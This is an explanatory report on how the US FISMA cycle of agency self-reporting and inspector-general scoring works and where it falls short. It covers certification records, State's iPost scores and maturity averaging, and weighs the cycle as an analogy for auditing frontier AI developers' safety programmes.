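# The FISMA cycle of agency self-assessment and inspector-general review as a model for auditing AI developers

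## How the annual FISMA cycle works

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) is the US law on how federal agencies protect their computer systems and the information in them. It replaced most of a 2002 act with the same initials. Each agency must run a security programme and report on it every year. An independent evaluator, usually the agency's inspector general (IG), must also evaluate the programme every year. The IG is a watchdog inside the agency who reports to both its head and Congress. The agency's report and the independent evaluation both go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the reporting rules, and OMB reports to Congress.

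For more than twenty years, federal agencies have faced the question of whether self-reports and independent reviews can show that a safety programme works, or only that someone has documented it. The same question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because lawmakers in Illinois and elsewhere have begun to require reports or audits from them. FISMA does not cover a developer's own safety programme, and neither the statute nor OMB's guidance offers the cycle as a model for one. The comparison is an analogy, and its value depends on how closely the two systems match.

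### Who owes what to whom

Congress placed the main duties in three neighbouring sections of title 44 of the U.S. Code. Section 3554, *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes the head of each agency responsible for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach or disruption could cause. Senior officials who run the agency's programmes must assess the risk to the systems they depend on, decide how much security those systems need, and test the controls periodically. The chief information officer (CIO) has the authority to ensure compliance across the agency and appoints a senior security officer who has information security as a primary duty. Each year, the CIO reports to the agency head on whether the security programme is effective and how repairs are progressing.

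The programme itself has eight parts:

- risk assessments
- policies that follow from them
- security plans for particular networks and systems
- training for staff and contractors
- testing
- a process for fixing weaknesses
- procedures for handling incidents
- plans for keeping systems running through a disruption

At least once a year, the agency must test its policies and practices, including the management, operational and technical controls of every system in its inventory. It must also notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred.

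The IG's duty is narrower. Section 3555 of the U.S. Code calls for a yearly independent evaluation that tests a representative subset of the agency's systems and assesses the effectiveness of its policies, procedures and practices. The IG can do the work or choose an outside auditor to do it. In an agency that has no IG, the agency head must hire an outside auditor, which makes the evaluation less independent because the person responsible for the programme picks its reviewer. An evaluator may rely in whole or in part on existing audits, and the agency may count tests from the independent evaluation towards its own yearly testing. Because the self-assessment and the independent evaluation can use the same test, agreement between them is not always independent confirmation.

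Under section 3553 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, OMB's director makes policy, oversees agencies and enforces compliance, while the Secretary of Homeland Security administers the policies day to day. The secretary can issue binding directives, order emergency action against a serious threat, and search agency systems for intruders and weaknesses without warning the agency first. Different arrangements apply to national security systems and to some defence and intelligence systems. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of this work and also continually scans agencies' internet-facing systems. These powers matter to the comparison with AI because they provide evidence about security from a source other than the agency or its IG.

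The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, must also periodically evaluate agency security and how agencies carry out the act. It may help an IG test controls as well. *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) is one of GAO's periodic evaluations and, as its title suggests, also covers the IGs' reviews. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards that agencies must follow and are assessed against.

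### One fiscal year in order

The federal fiscal year (FY) begins on October 1 and takes its number from the calendar year in which it ends. Each year, an agency reports on its own security by answering the questions and supplying the counts in the CIO metrics, and the IG scores the same programme using a second questionnaire, the IG metrics. OMB prepares the IG metrics with the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). Congress established CIGIE in 2008 as an independent entity within the executive branch, and CIGIE's own systems also go through a FISMA audit (CIGIE, 2026).

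*Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), issued by OMB's director, set most of the deadlines in the FY 2025 calendar below.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | OMB | Issues the year's guidance |
| January 31, April 25 and August 1, 2025 | CIO | Submits quarterly CIO metrics |
| April 3, 2025 | OMB and CIGIE | Complete the IG metrics |
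| August 1, 2025 | IG | Submits scores on the IG metrics |
| October 31, 2025 | CIO, IG and agency head | Submit the annual CIO metrics, the agency's and IG's annual reports, and the head's letter |
| March 1, 2026 | OMB | Statutory deadline for its report to Congress |

The guidance arrived three and a half months into the year it covered, and the first CIO submission was due sixteen days later. CISA's *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025) supplements the guidance by listing the questions. The largest agencies had to answer all of them, while smaller agencies had to answer only those that tracked a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. Where monitoring software can supply a figure, CISA enters it in CyberScope, the government's reporting tool, at least two weeks before the quarterly deadline, and the agency reviews it.

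IG fieldwork overlaps with these steps. Auditors at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) worked from December 2024 to August 2025, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025). They began before OMB issued its guidance and about four months before the IG metrics were final. This is workable because the questions change little from year to year. At the end of the fieldwork, the IG gives each answer a maturity level from 1 to 5, and OMB normally treats level 4 as effective.

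IG findings are due in August so that they can inform the budget. IGs used to release them with the October reports, and Young explained that an agency might then wait two years or more for money to fix the problems. Starting in FY 2022, OMB moved the due date to July, closer to the drafting of the President's budget, and for FY 2025 it was August 1. The score therefore cannot reflect the last two months of the fiscal year.

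In October the agency head signs a letter to the OMB director and the Secretary of Homeland Security. OMB requires the letter as confirmation that the head knows the state of the agency's security and stands behind the report. The letter must assess whether the agency's policies and practices are adequate and effective, and give the number of incidents. For each major incident, it must also describe which controls failed, what risk assessments the agency had done on the system beforehand, and whether the system complied with security requirements at the time. The last item is useful because it helps readers judge whether complying with the requirements prevents major incidents.

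The agency also sends its annual report to several congressional committees and GAO, and OMB does not review or clear that version. OMB then summarises the incidents and the IG evaluations in its own report to Congress, which can be late. GAO dates OMB's FY 2020 report to May 21, 2021, eleven weeks after the statutory deadline. The public may wait even longer for an individual IG's findings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), which covers FY 2025, came out on July 14, 2026, more than eleven months after IG scores for that year were due.

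OMB and Homeland Security did not issue the usual annual instructions for FY 2026, according to the NCUA Office of Inspector General's *National Credit Union Administration Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Audit* (2026), a review of the agency that supervises credit unions. As of June 24, 2026, OMB's online list of memoranda included no FISMA guidance for the year. Instead, OMB and CIGIE sent IGs a joint message on March 17, 2026, telling them to reuse the FY 2025 metrics, which consist of 20 core questions answered every year and 5 supplemental ones. The two bodies had earlier planned to re-evaluate the metrics for FY 2026, but the questions did not change.

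The evaluations went ahead anyway because the statute requires them even when OMB is silent. At the credit union agency, the IG hired an accounting firm, Sikich, which did its fieldwork from March to July 2026 and examined selected controls on 4 of 67 systems. The IG published the result on August 13. Three days earlier, the Treasury Office of Inspector General had issued *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), a contractor's evaluation of a small body that oversees restoration work after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

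These two reports use the same questionnaire for the same fiscal year but cover different months. Sikich's covers October 1, 2025 to July 13, 2026, and the one by the Treasury IG's contractor covers April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026. Both IGs reviewed their contractor's work but did not offer their own conclusions on the agency's security. An "IG's rating" is therefore sometimes the rating of an accounting firm that the IG hired and whose work it checked.

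### From compliance to effectiveness

CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) gives the usual account of the 2014 reform, which is that IGs once judged compliance and must now judge effectiveness. It calls the new focus on effectiveness the key change for IGs. Before the reform took hold, their reporting guidance consisted largely of yes/no questions, such as whether the agency had provided security awareness training to its workforce. An agency could earn a yes with a slide deck and an attendance list, whether or not the training had made staff any harder to fool.

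The wording of the two statutes makes the change look smaller. An editorial note in the U.S. Code (2017) traces the old section 3545 to the 2002 act and matches it with today's section 3555. Under that earlier text, the U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation*, the evaluation was already meant "to determine the effectiveness" of the programme and had to include tests on a representative subset of systems. After testing, the evaluator had to assess compliance with the act and with related policies and standards, which Congress replaced in 2014 with the effectiveness of the agency's policies, procedures and practices.

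Congress also dropped the 2002 requirement that the assessment be "made on the basis of the results of the testing". Testing is still compulsory, but the text no longer ties the overall judgement to it, even though the reform gave IGs a better question to answer. It is hard to know whether anyone intended this, and an IG who takes the duty seriously will use the test results regardless.

After the law changed, CIGIE and its partners replaced the yes/no questions with the maturity scale in stages, starting with the continuous monitoring of systems in 2015 and reaching every subject by 2017. To judge whether a control is "effective", IGs can use NIST's definition, which requires that the control is in place correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the version that OMB and CIGIE settled that April, encourages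 IGs to look at the practical security impact of weak controls and not just at the "mere presence or absence of controls". OMB still saw a need for this advice a decade after the reform, which suggests that the habit of checking only whether controls exist has persisted.

This report distinguishes document evidence from test evidence, though neither term comes from the statute. Document evidence shows that a policy, plan or record exists. Test evidence shows, by trying or measuring a control, that the control does what it should. For example, an agency may have a written backup plan that names the systems to copy every night, the person in charge and the number of hours within which service must return. The plan, with its signature and the date of its last review, is document evidence. Someone produces test evidence by restoring the database from last night's copy on a spare machine, checking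 that the records are complete and timing the job. This test can reveal that the copies are unreadable, which reading the plan cannot, even if the plan is flawless.

An auditor who reads the log of a restoration that agency staff carried out last spring is using a document as second-hand test evidence. That evidence is only as good as the drill and how honestly staff recorded it. Much of what an outside reviewer sees is of this type, since repeating every test would take too long. Document evidence is also useful in its own right. Without a plan, there is no agreed standard for a successful restoration, and a drill may work once only because a particular engineer was on duty.

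### What an AI developer would put under review

An AI developer's safety programme has parts that roughly correspond to these. The top-level part is a safety framework, the developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Model evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, before release and often after. Safeguards keep dangerous abilities out of reach, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out harmful answers, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft or tampering. Incident reporting covers how the company notices that something has gone wrong and whom it tells. The framework is document evidence. Model evaluations are test evidence, but mostly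 about the model. A result showing that a model can help an attacker does not show that the company's filters would stop the attacker, or that its managers held back the release as the company had promised in its framework.

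## What agencies report about themselves

Most of what an agency's chief information officer (CIO) reports to OMB comes from staff several levels below. The people who run a computer system describe it, assess it and list its faults. A senior official accepts whatever risk remains, and the CIO's office adds up the results for the whole agency. All of these people can answer truthfully and still give OMB a wrong idea of how secure the agency is.

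### From the inventory to the metrics

Agencies begin with the inventory of major information systems that FISMA requires them to keep and update each year. It must include systems that contractors run for them. An agency's bureaus and offices generally supply the entries. Most of the percentages the agency later reports use the number of listed systems as the denominator, so an agency that has tested 95 of its 100 listed systems reports 95 percent even if it owns 20 unlisted ones. No one chooses controls for an unlisted system or signs off on it. GAO's *Information Security* (2007) describes one agency whose count rose by about 300 percent in a year and another whose count fell by about half. One IG doubted an inventory because the agency had taken its components' numbers without checking them. An AI developer's inventory would have the same weakness if it left out models that only the company's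 own staff use.

The system's owner then rates it as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a breach or failure would do. The rating determines the minimum set of controls. An owner who rates a system too low can install fewer controls and still truthfully report that all the required ones are in place. Even where the ratings were right, agencies did not always put the most work into the most important systems. According to GAO, agencies reported that for fiscal year 2006 they had tested recovery plans for 80 percent of low-risk systems but only 64 percent of high-risk ones.

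Owners choose the controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. They start from the baseline for the system's rating, adjust it, and write the result into a security plan. Other offices provide many of the controls. A system in a shared data centre, for instance, depends on the centre's guards, backup power and firewalls. NIST calls these common controls, and the system "inherits" them. The owner can list an inherited control as in place because the office that provides it says it is. If that office has misconfigured a firewall, every plan that relies on the firewall is wrong in the same way.

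Contractor-run systems raise a similar problem. Each year OMB asked IGs whether their agencies made sure these systems met federal requirements. Fifteen IGs answered "almost always" in 2006 but only eight in 2008, according to OMB's *Fiscal Year 2008 Report to Congress*. Between 2007 and 2008, the number of systems run by outside parties rose from 1,353 to 1,909.

Assessors, who may be agency staff or contractors, then check the controls by reading documents, interviewing people or trying the controls out. The agency counts the system as tested whichever mix of methods they use. GAO found that agencies' policies did not tell assessors how to match the depth and breadth of testing to the risk. At one agency, management reported applying its secure settings for a particular product at least 96 percent of the time, while the IG put the figure between 0 and 50 percent.

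A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. Federal agencies long called the assessment "certification" and the official's decision "accreditation". The signed decision is now called an authorization to operate. The official who signs takes responsibility for the risk, which may be large, so an authorization is weak evidence that a system is secure. OMB required a new authorization before any significant change and at least every three years, as GAO's *Information Security* (2004) explains. A valid authorization could therefore rest on tests that were almost three years old. Systems can also keep running after their authorizations expire, and some agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management, have let them do so. OMB told Congress in its report for fiscal year 2003 that most security weaknesses were in systems with an out-of-date authorization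 or none.

Any weakness that the assessors or outside auditors find should go into a plan of action and milestones, with the money needed and a due date for each repair. The system's staff usually update the entries and mark them closed. If nobody repeats the test that exposed a weakness, a closed entry means only that someone believes the repair is done. GAO found weaknesses that agencies had reported as corrected but that still existed, and others that agencies had noted in self-assessments but never entered in their plans. An agency may therefore have few open entries because it fixed many weaknesses or because it recorded few of them.

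Finally, the CIO's office combines the bureaus' figures to answer the CIO metrics. Until 2009 agencies emailed these answers to OMB in hundreds of spreadsheets, which took three full-time employees to compile, as Vivek Kundra, then the federal CIO, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that October. A reader at OMB sees only totals, so they cannot tell a careful assessment from a hasty one. The CIO may also have a stake in the totals. At the State Department, for example, the CIO authorized nearly all systems, apart from one class of highly secret ones, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2011).

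### The certification record, 2002 to 2008

For most of FISMA's first decade, OMB treated the share of systems that agencies had certified and accredited as a main measure of progress. OMB gave these figures for the major agencies:

| Fiscal year | Systems reported | Certified and accredited | With a tested contingency plan | With tested security controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7,957 | 47% | 35% | 60% |
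| 2003 | 7,998 | 62% | 48% | 64% |
| 2004 | 8,623 | 77% | 57% | 76% |
| 2005 | 10,289 | 85% | 61% | 72% |
| 2006 | 10,595 | 88% | 77% | 88% |
| 2007 | 10,304 | 92% | 86% | 95% |
| 2008 | 10,679 | 96% | 92% | 93% |

Some agencies' figures rose quickly. OMB reported that the Department of Labor went from 58 to 96 percent in fiscal year 2004, and a year later it praised the Department of Veterans Affairs for going from 14 to 100 percent. When the government-wide figure passed 90 percent in fiscal year 2007, OMB told senators this was a "significant milestone".

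The table itself gives some reason for caution. In fiscal year 2005, agencies had authorized 85 percent of their systems but had tested contingency plans for only 61 percent. Officials had therefore accepted the risk of running at least 24 percent of all systems without a tested plan for restoring them.

GAO had already checked the reported percentages in 2004. It asked 24 agencies whether their certification processes met basic criteria, such as a current risk assessment and an evaluation of the controls, and all of them said yes. GAO then read the files on 32 systems at the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the EPA and NASA, four agencies it had picked mainly because they reported high percentages. The files did not always meet the criteria, and three of the four agencies had no routine check on the files' quality. GAO did not test any computers, so the shortfalls it found were in the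 paperwork itself.

For fiscal year 2006, when agencies reported certifying 88 percent of their systems, ten IGs rated their agency's certification process poor or failing. The year before, seven had rated it poor and none failing. According to GAO, the IGs of at least three agencies that reported more than 90 percent rated the process poor. IGs found authorized systems whose controls or contingency plans nobody had properly tested, and certification files with no risk assessment or security plan.

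The share of IGs who rated the process satisfactory or better then rose from 76 percent in fiscal year 2007 to 92 percent in 2008, so the later percentages probably reflected better work than the earlier ones. GAO still found weaknesses in the agency-wide security programmes of 23 of the 24 major agencies, though few large organisations have none. It is more telling that eight IGs disagreed with their own CIOs in 2008 about how many employees and contractors had received security training, which should be one of the easier things to count. OMB also had doubts, and in the same report that announced 96 percent, it suggested changing the metrics and moving from periodic compliance reports towards continuous monitoring, as FCW's *Administration will review FISMA metrics* (2009) noted.

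### The State Department's binders and scores

The State Department is the best-documented case of how much work certification took and of an attempt to replace it with something quicker. For its first round of certification, the department assembled a team of 155 people to review all its systems, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2005). In October 2009 John Streufert, the department's chief information security officer, appeared before the U.S. Senate subcommittee with about 2,000 pages of documents for a single system. He was due to produce them for the third time and expected it to take eight months.

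Streufert testified that the department had spent $133 million over six years on such studies for 150 major systems. The studies ran to 95,000 pages, or 50 feet of shelving, at roughly $1,400 a page. The average was about $890,000 and 630 pages per system, so the one on the dolly was much longer than most. The figures excluded related products such as the security plans and the databases that tracked the department's inventory and plans of action. Senator Tom Carper, who chaired the hearing, said that agencies across the government were about to spend another $1.3 billion on similar paperwork.

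Streufert complained that the documents were "out of date within days of being published" and could give readers a false sense of security, though he did not object to their contents. He also warned that the worst mistake would be to do less than the department was already doing, and he wanted a stronger system in place before anyone gave up the paperwork. Kundra told the same U.S. Senate hearing that the files were far more secure than the systems they were supposed to protect. But he also defended the process because it made the officials who own a system think about its risks before it went live.

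The department's alternative was a custom application called iPost, which drew on tools that State already used to manage its Windows computers. *Federal Information Security* (Streufert, 2010) describes scans of every connected computer and server at least every 36 hours, and a check of security settings twice a month. Each weakness added points to a computer's risk score. In August 2010, a missing critical patch (a software repair) added 10 points, a missing low-risk patch added 3, and an antivirus file more than six days out of date added 6 for each further day. iPost added up the points for each site, adjusted for the site's size, and converted the result into a letter grade from A+ to F. Senior managers received the grades every month, while local administrators could see each day which repairs mattered most.

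Between July 2008 and July 2009, the risk score for the department's main unclassified network fell by nearly 90 percent at overseas sites and 89 percent at domestic ones. Scores then levelled off, and the department decided to make each grade three times harder to earn by the end of fiscal year 2010. Streufert also said the programme had cut certification costs by more than 60 percent, according to Redmond Magazine's *Fight Over Windows Based Security Protocol* (2011).

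At the hearing, GAO's Gregory Wilshusen called the system promising but said that GAO had not tested its figures. GAO then reviewed iPost in 2011 and concluded that it had improved security at State by giving staff more timely information and a reason to act on it. Of 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, 34 found iPost very or moderately helpful for identifying vulnerabilities.

The scores covered only part of the department's risk, however. State scored Windows computers but not the rest of the network, including firewalls, databases and about 5,000 routers and switches, although a weakness in any of these could also put the Windows computers at risk. Officials had picked the ten things to score because existing tools could measure them, which left out physical security, staff vetting and planning for disruptions. For software flaws, State started with a public severity scale that gives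 a flaw the same base score wherever it occurs. The department used a formula to spread the scores out, but it did not adjust them for the threats it faced or the harm a flaw could do there.

Even the Windows computers often went unscanned. GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7 percent had reached every Windows computer at the site, while 28 percent had reached fewer than two in five. Some of the computers may have been switched off. State penalised missed scans with 5 points after 15 days and another point for each further week, but a single severe flaw could bring a penalty of 10. iPost deleted a missed computer's earlier scan results once they were too old to be useful. A computer with several severe flaws could therefore get a better score because scans had stopped reaching it.

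A score could also fall in other ways while the risk stayed the same. If a local administrator could not fix a weakness for technical or organisational reasons, State could grant an exception and move the points to another unit. State also curved scores for fairness and transferred responsibility for some overseas computers to domestic offices. GAO warned managers not to assume that a lower score meant less risk to the department. It also found that State had not included iPost's results in its formal security plan or its plan of action and milestones, so weaknesses with an exception could be missing from the list meant to track their repair.

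The 90 percent reduction could still be accurate. GAO's sample of scans dates from a year after the reported drop, and administrators were clearly using iPost to find and fix real flaws. But the reduction was in a total of points for the weaknesses that State had chosen to count. Finding out whether the department had become harder to break into requires trying to break in. State did run penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission, and Streufert told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that 80 percent of the successful attacks had used known vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities came from the same public database that iPost used for its scores, which is a good reason to think that fixing them helped.

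### Compliance without targets

GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2013) criticises the government's FISMA metrics, including the CIO metrics, for dealing mainly with compliance rather than effectiveness. Kundra had illustrated the difference to the Senate subcommittee by contrasting whether an agency has a programme for patching its software with how long it takes to patch its systems.

GAO had earlier found that 30 of the 31 CIO metrics for fiscal year 2010 had no performance target. An agency could report that 60 percent of its computers had some protection, with no standard for whether that was acceptable. The Department of Homeland Security, which by then wrote the metrics, added targets for 2012, but only to metrics that supported one of three White House priorities. One target was for 75 percent of users to log in with a federal identity card. Metrics for data protection, incident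 response and the repair of known weaknesses still had no targets. Department officials agreed that more targets were necessary but said they lacked the resources and legal authority to set them. The 2012 metrics also did not specifically cover whether agencies had carried out periodic risk assessments or written security plans, although FISMA requires both.

GAO's most striking examples come from the separate questions for IGs, many of which then asked only whether an agency had established a programme. One IG confirmed that an agency had fully implemented software scanning. The systems that the IG reviewed had the capability, but the agency was not fully scanning any of them. Another IG reported that an agency updated its inventory of contractor systems every year, but when GAO examined that agency, it received three inventories that all held different information. Both IGs could defend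 their answers as literally true. A third IG's answer is harder to defend, and better questions would not have prevented it. That IG reported that an agency fixed its weaknesses on time in the same year that the IG's own audit counted 4,377 unrepaired ones.

GAO recommended metrics on risk assessments, security plans and effectiveness, and confirmed in fiscal year 2016 that OMB had added them. GAO's criticism of the questions therefore applies to an older set of metrics than the one agencies report on now.

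### What automated feeds changed

In October 2009 OMB replaced the emailed spreadsheets with a reporting system called CyberScope. By 2013 agencies were also sending monthly data feeds to CyberScope. For fiscal year 2012, Homeland Security set agencies a goal of automatically monitoring at least 80 percent of their equipment. It was measured separately for tools that list the equipment, check its settings and look for vulnerabilities. According to GAO, 17 of the 24 major agencies reported reaching the goal for the first two, and 16 for vulnerabilities.

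With data feeds, a bureau no longer has to estimate how many of its computers lack a patch, because software counts them and CISA now enters the result. A network scan can also find devices missing from the inventory. The figures are also more recent. Streufert told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that State could check its systems 72 times as often as the three-year certification cycle required, and that a department and its IG could then argue over data that were 15 days old.

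Even with automation, someone has to decide what to count. In fiscal year 2011 the Department of Defense reported that tools monitored the settings on 95 percent of its equipment. A year later the figure was 53 percent, and OMB attributed the drop to a change in the reporting criteria. The Department of Agriculture's figure for automated equipment lists fell from 100 to 69 percent over the same period, and OMB officials told GAO that they did not know why. These drops may not mean that security got worse at either department.

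Many controls also can't be checked by a scanner. State worked from a list of 20 critical controls drawn up by government and industry experts. Fifteen were suitable for automated checks, but in October 2009 State was running such checks in only four or five of those areas. A tool can confirm that backup software is installed, but not that the data can be restored. And software can't decide whether to accept a risk. GAO, citing NIST, pointed out that an official still has to review the risk and accept it explicitly, and State had granted some of its exceptions for a year or more. A data feed can show OMB that a server has gone a year without a patch, but not whether an official reviewed and accepted the risk.

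## How inspectors general test and score an agency

The IG's evaluation is the main yearly check on what agencies report about themselves. An IG examines a few systems closely, scores the agency from 1 to 5 on each of 25 questions, and combines the scores into an overall rating of effective or not effective. Every IG uses the same questions, but IGs have so much discretion over the overall rating that agencies with identical scores have received opposite ratings.

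### Choosing systems and gathering evidence

Some of the IG metrics concern the whole agency, such as whether it has a strategy for managing cyber risk. Others require the IG to test particular systems, and the representative subset that FISMA calls for can be very small. For its FY 2025 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General chose a single system, the network that provides the agency's internal and external connections. This was a sensible choice because the network holds personal information and everyone depends on it, but one system can't represent all the others.

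A slightly larger sample does not help much. The contractor that evaluated the credit union agency for FY 2026 looked at 4 of 67 systems. If 7 of those 67 had the same serious flaw, a random sample of four would miss all of them about 64 percent of the time. An IG therefore learns much less from finding no flaw than from finding one, which is a definite result. IGs can improve their chances of finding serious flaws by picking the systems that matter most, but they then can't use the results to estimate how common a flaw is across the agency.

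The problem is worse at large agencies. In GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), officials from several agencies said that audits of large agencies focus on policies and procedures because auditors have time for only limited testing in each division. Auditors review some large divisions every year and request the same documents each time. Small agencies tend to get more thorough audits because they have fewer divisions.

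The EPA's auditors gathered evidence by interviewing staff and inspecting documents about the agency's technology. Since 2018, CIGIE has published a guide that suggests sources of evidence and test steps, so that IGs at different agencies look for similar things. In the FY 2025 IG metrics, OMB also advises IGs to consider other audits, vulnerability scans, penetration tests, progress on old recommendations and the year's security incidents.

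One of the EPA findings shows the value of checking what a control does. The agency's data loss prevention tool, software meant to stop sensitive information from leaving its network, did not block data that appeared to include Social Security and credit card numbers.

### Scoring one question

The IG assigns the agency a maturity level on each question. One FY 2025 question begins, "To what extent does the organization use flaw remediation processes", and covers how the agency finds and repairs weaknesses in its software. The table shows the general meaning of each level next to what the IG looks for on this question.

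| Level | General meaning | Repairing software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to problems as they arise | No written policy |
| 2, defined | Written policies that staff do not follow consistently | Written procedures for finding, reporting and correcting flaws, and for installing patches by set deadlines |
| 3, consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of how well they work | Staff prioritise, test and install patches on time, and patch critical flaws within 30 days |
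| 4, managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and makes changes as a result | Central management, automated patching of operating systems, and reliable performance measures |
| 5, optimized | Established practices that the agency updates as threats and technology change | Automated patching of all applications and network devices, and deeper analysis of software code |

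Suppose an agency has a good patching policy, but several of its bureaus regularly miss the deadlines. It is at level 2. To reach level 3, it must get the bureaus to follow the policy and patch critical flaws within 30 days. To reach level 4, it must also manage patching centrally, use automated tools for operating systems where such tools exist and are safe, and track how well the process works, using figures that are accurate, consistent and reproducible.

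Most of the improvement in security comes between levels 2 and 3, when the agency installs the patches. The 30-day limit stays the same at level 4. An agency at level 4 is better able to notice when patching slows down, but it may not patch any faster than an agency at level 3. OMB nevertheless sets level 4 as the threshold for an effective rating.

### From 25 questions to one rating

The questions fall into ten domains, such as security training and incident response, and the domains fall into six functions. The functions come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used outline of what a security programme should do.

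| Function | Domains | Core questions | Supplemental questions, FY 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Cybersecurity governance; supply chain risk | 1 | 3 |
| Identify | Risk and asset management | 5 | 1 |
| Protect | Configuration; identity and access; data protection and privacy; training | 8 | 0 |
| Detect | Continuous monitoring | 2 | 1 |
| Respond | Incident response | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | Contingency planning | 2 | 0 |

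IGs use the scores on individual questions to rate each domain, the domain ratings to rate each function, and the function ratings to rate the whole programme. According to CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), IGs used the most frequent score at each step until FY 2022 and have calculated an average since FY 2023.

The two rules can give quite different results. Take a domain with seven questions, three at level 2 and four at level 4. Level 4 is the most frequent score, so under the old rule the whole domain was at level 4. The average is:

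(3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 7 = 22/7 ≈ 3.14

The old rule also allowed a single answer to change the score sharply. If one of the four level-4 answers drops to level 2, the most frequent score falls from 4 to 2, while the average only falls from 3.14 to 2.86. How weak the minority of answers were also made no difference. If those three answers had been at level 1 instead of level 2, the domain would still have been at level 4, although its average would have been 2.71. OMB and CIGIE switched to averages after analysing earlier years' data and finding that averages came closer to the maturity levels IGs had assessed.

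The overall average counts each function equally, however many questions it contains. In a hypothetical example that OMB included in the FY 2025 IG metrics, an agency averages 2.0 on the core questions for Govern, 3.6 for Identify, 4.0 for Protect, 3.0 for Detect, 4.0 for Respond and 3.4 for Recover, and its overall core average is the mean of these six numbers, 3.3. Govern has only one core question, on whether outside suppliers meet the agency's security requirements, so that question carries as much weight as the eight in Protect combined.

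Until FY 2025 the supplier question was one of six core questions in Identify, and there were only five functions. An agency that scored 2 on that question and 4 on all the others would have had a core average of at least 3.80 under the old grouping. With the same security, it gets 3.67 under the new one. This matters because CIGIE found that agencies scored lower on this question than on any other core question in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

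### The inspector general's discretion

An IG has discretion over the rating and may call a programme effective even if it falls short of level 4. IGs do not automatically round the averages to a whole level. CIGIE gives the example of an agency that averages 3.4 on its core questions and 3.7 on its supplemental ones. Its IG may decide that the programme is effective because the supplemental average is higher and the agency has made progress on its outstanding weaknesses. Another IG could follow the same guidance and decide the opposite because neither average reaches 4.

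Some discretion is justified. A small agency with a narrow mission, simple systems and a modest budget might spend more on reaching level 4 than the extra security is worth. A large intelligence agency might reasonably accept nothing below level 5. OMB requires IGs to explain their overall ratings, so readers can see the reasoning. For individual questions, though, an IG must write a comment only when the score is below 4, so a favourable score takes slightly less work.

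The EPA's FY 2025 rating also depended on judgement. The agency's IG scored it at level 4 on 19 of the 25 questions and lower on the other six, and did not test any question above level 4. The average over all 25 could therefore have been no higher than 3.76, but the IG rated the whole programme at level 4. The IG also reported that the agency had not updated its security plans to cover supply chain controls, and that some offices had not removed access from staff with major security duties who had skipped required training.

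The highest level an IG chooses to test can also affect the score. An official in the EPA IG's office told GAO that for FY 2020 the IG tested only up to level 3, gave the agency a 3 in all five functions, and still rated it effective. The EPA could not have scored a 4 that year, however good its security was. Some of the rise from 3 to 4 may therefore come from the higher testing limit, and the published scores do not show how much.

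### How many agencies are effective

GAO's figures cover the 23 large civilian agencies. In its 2022 report, GAO found that IGs had rated 7 of them (30 percent) effective for FY 2020. Its 2024 report gives 5 (22 percent) for FY 2021 and 8 (35 percent) for FY 2022, the highest number in the six years from FY 2017. CIGIE, however, found that about 60 percent of agencies were effective throughout FY 2020 to FY 2023.

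Both figures are right because they cover different groups of agencies. CIGIE counted 84 to 86 agencies, including 60 or more small or independent bodies that were not in GAO's group. GAO also left out the Department of Defense, which classifies its results. If 60 percent of 84 agencies were effective in FY 2022, about 50 were effective, and only 8 of those were in GAO's group. Around 70 percent of the small or independent agencies must therefore have been effective.

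CIGIE reported that effectiveness was "approximately 45 percent higher" at small agencies than at large ones, which has to mean 45 percentage points. If about 30 percent of large agencies and 75 percent of small ones were effective, the overall rate would be close to 60 percent. If small agencies were only 45 percent more likely to be effective than large ones, with the same rate for large agencies, the overall rate would be about 40 percent.

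CIGIE did not investigate the cause of the gap, but it suggested, plausibly, that large agencies find it harder to apply the same controls across many bureaus. The underlying scores are much closer than the ratings, however. From FY 2020 to FY 2023, small agencies averaged between 3.02 and 3.45 in the five functions, and large agencies between 2.83 and 3.58. Large agencies did better in the Respond function, and small agencies scored only about 5 percent higher in the other four.

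Many small agencies may have reached level 4 in three functions, which was enough for an effective rating under the old rule, and done badly in the other two. Their IGs may also have been more willing to accept level 3. CIGIE's averages can't separate these explanations, but I wouldn't assume that the gap in security is as large as the gap in ratings.

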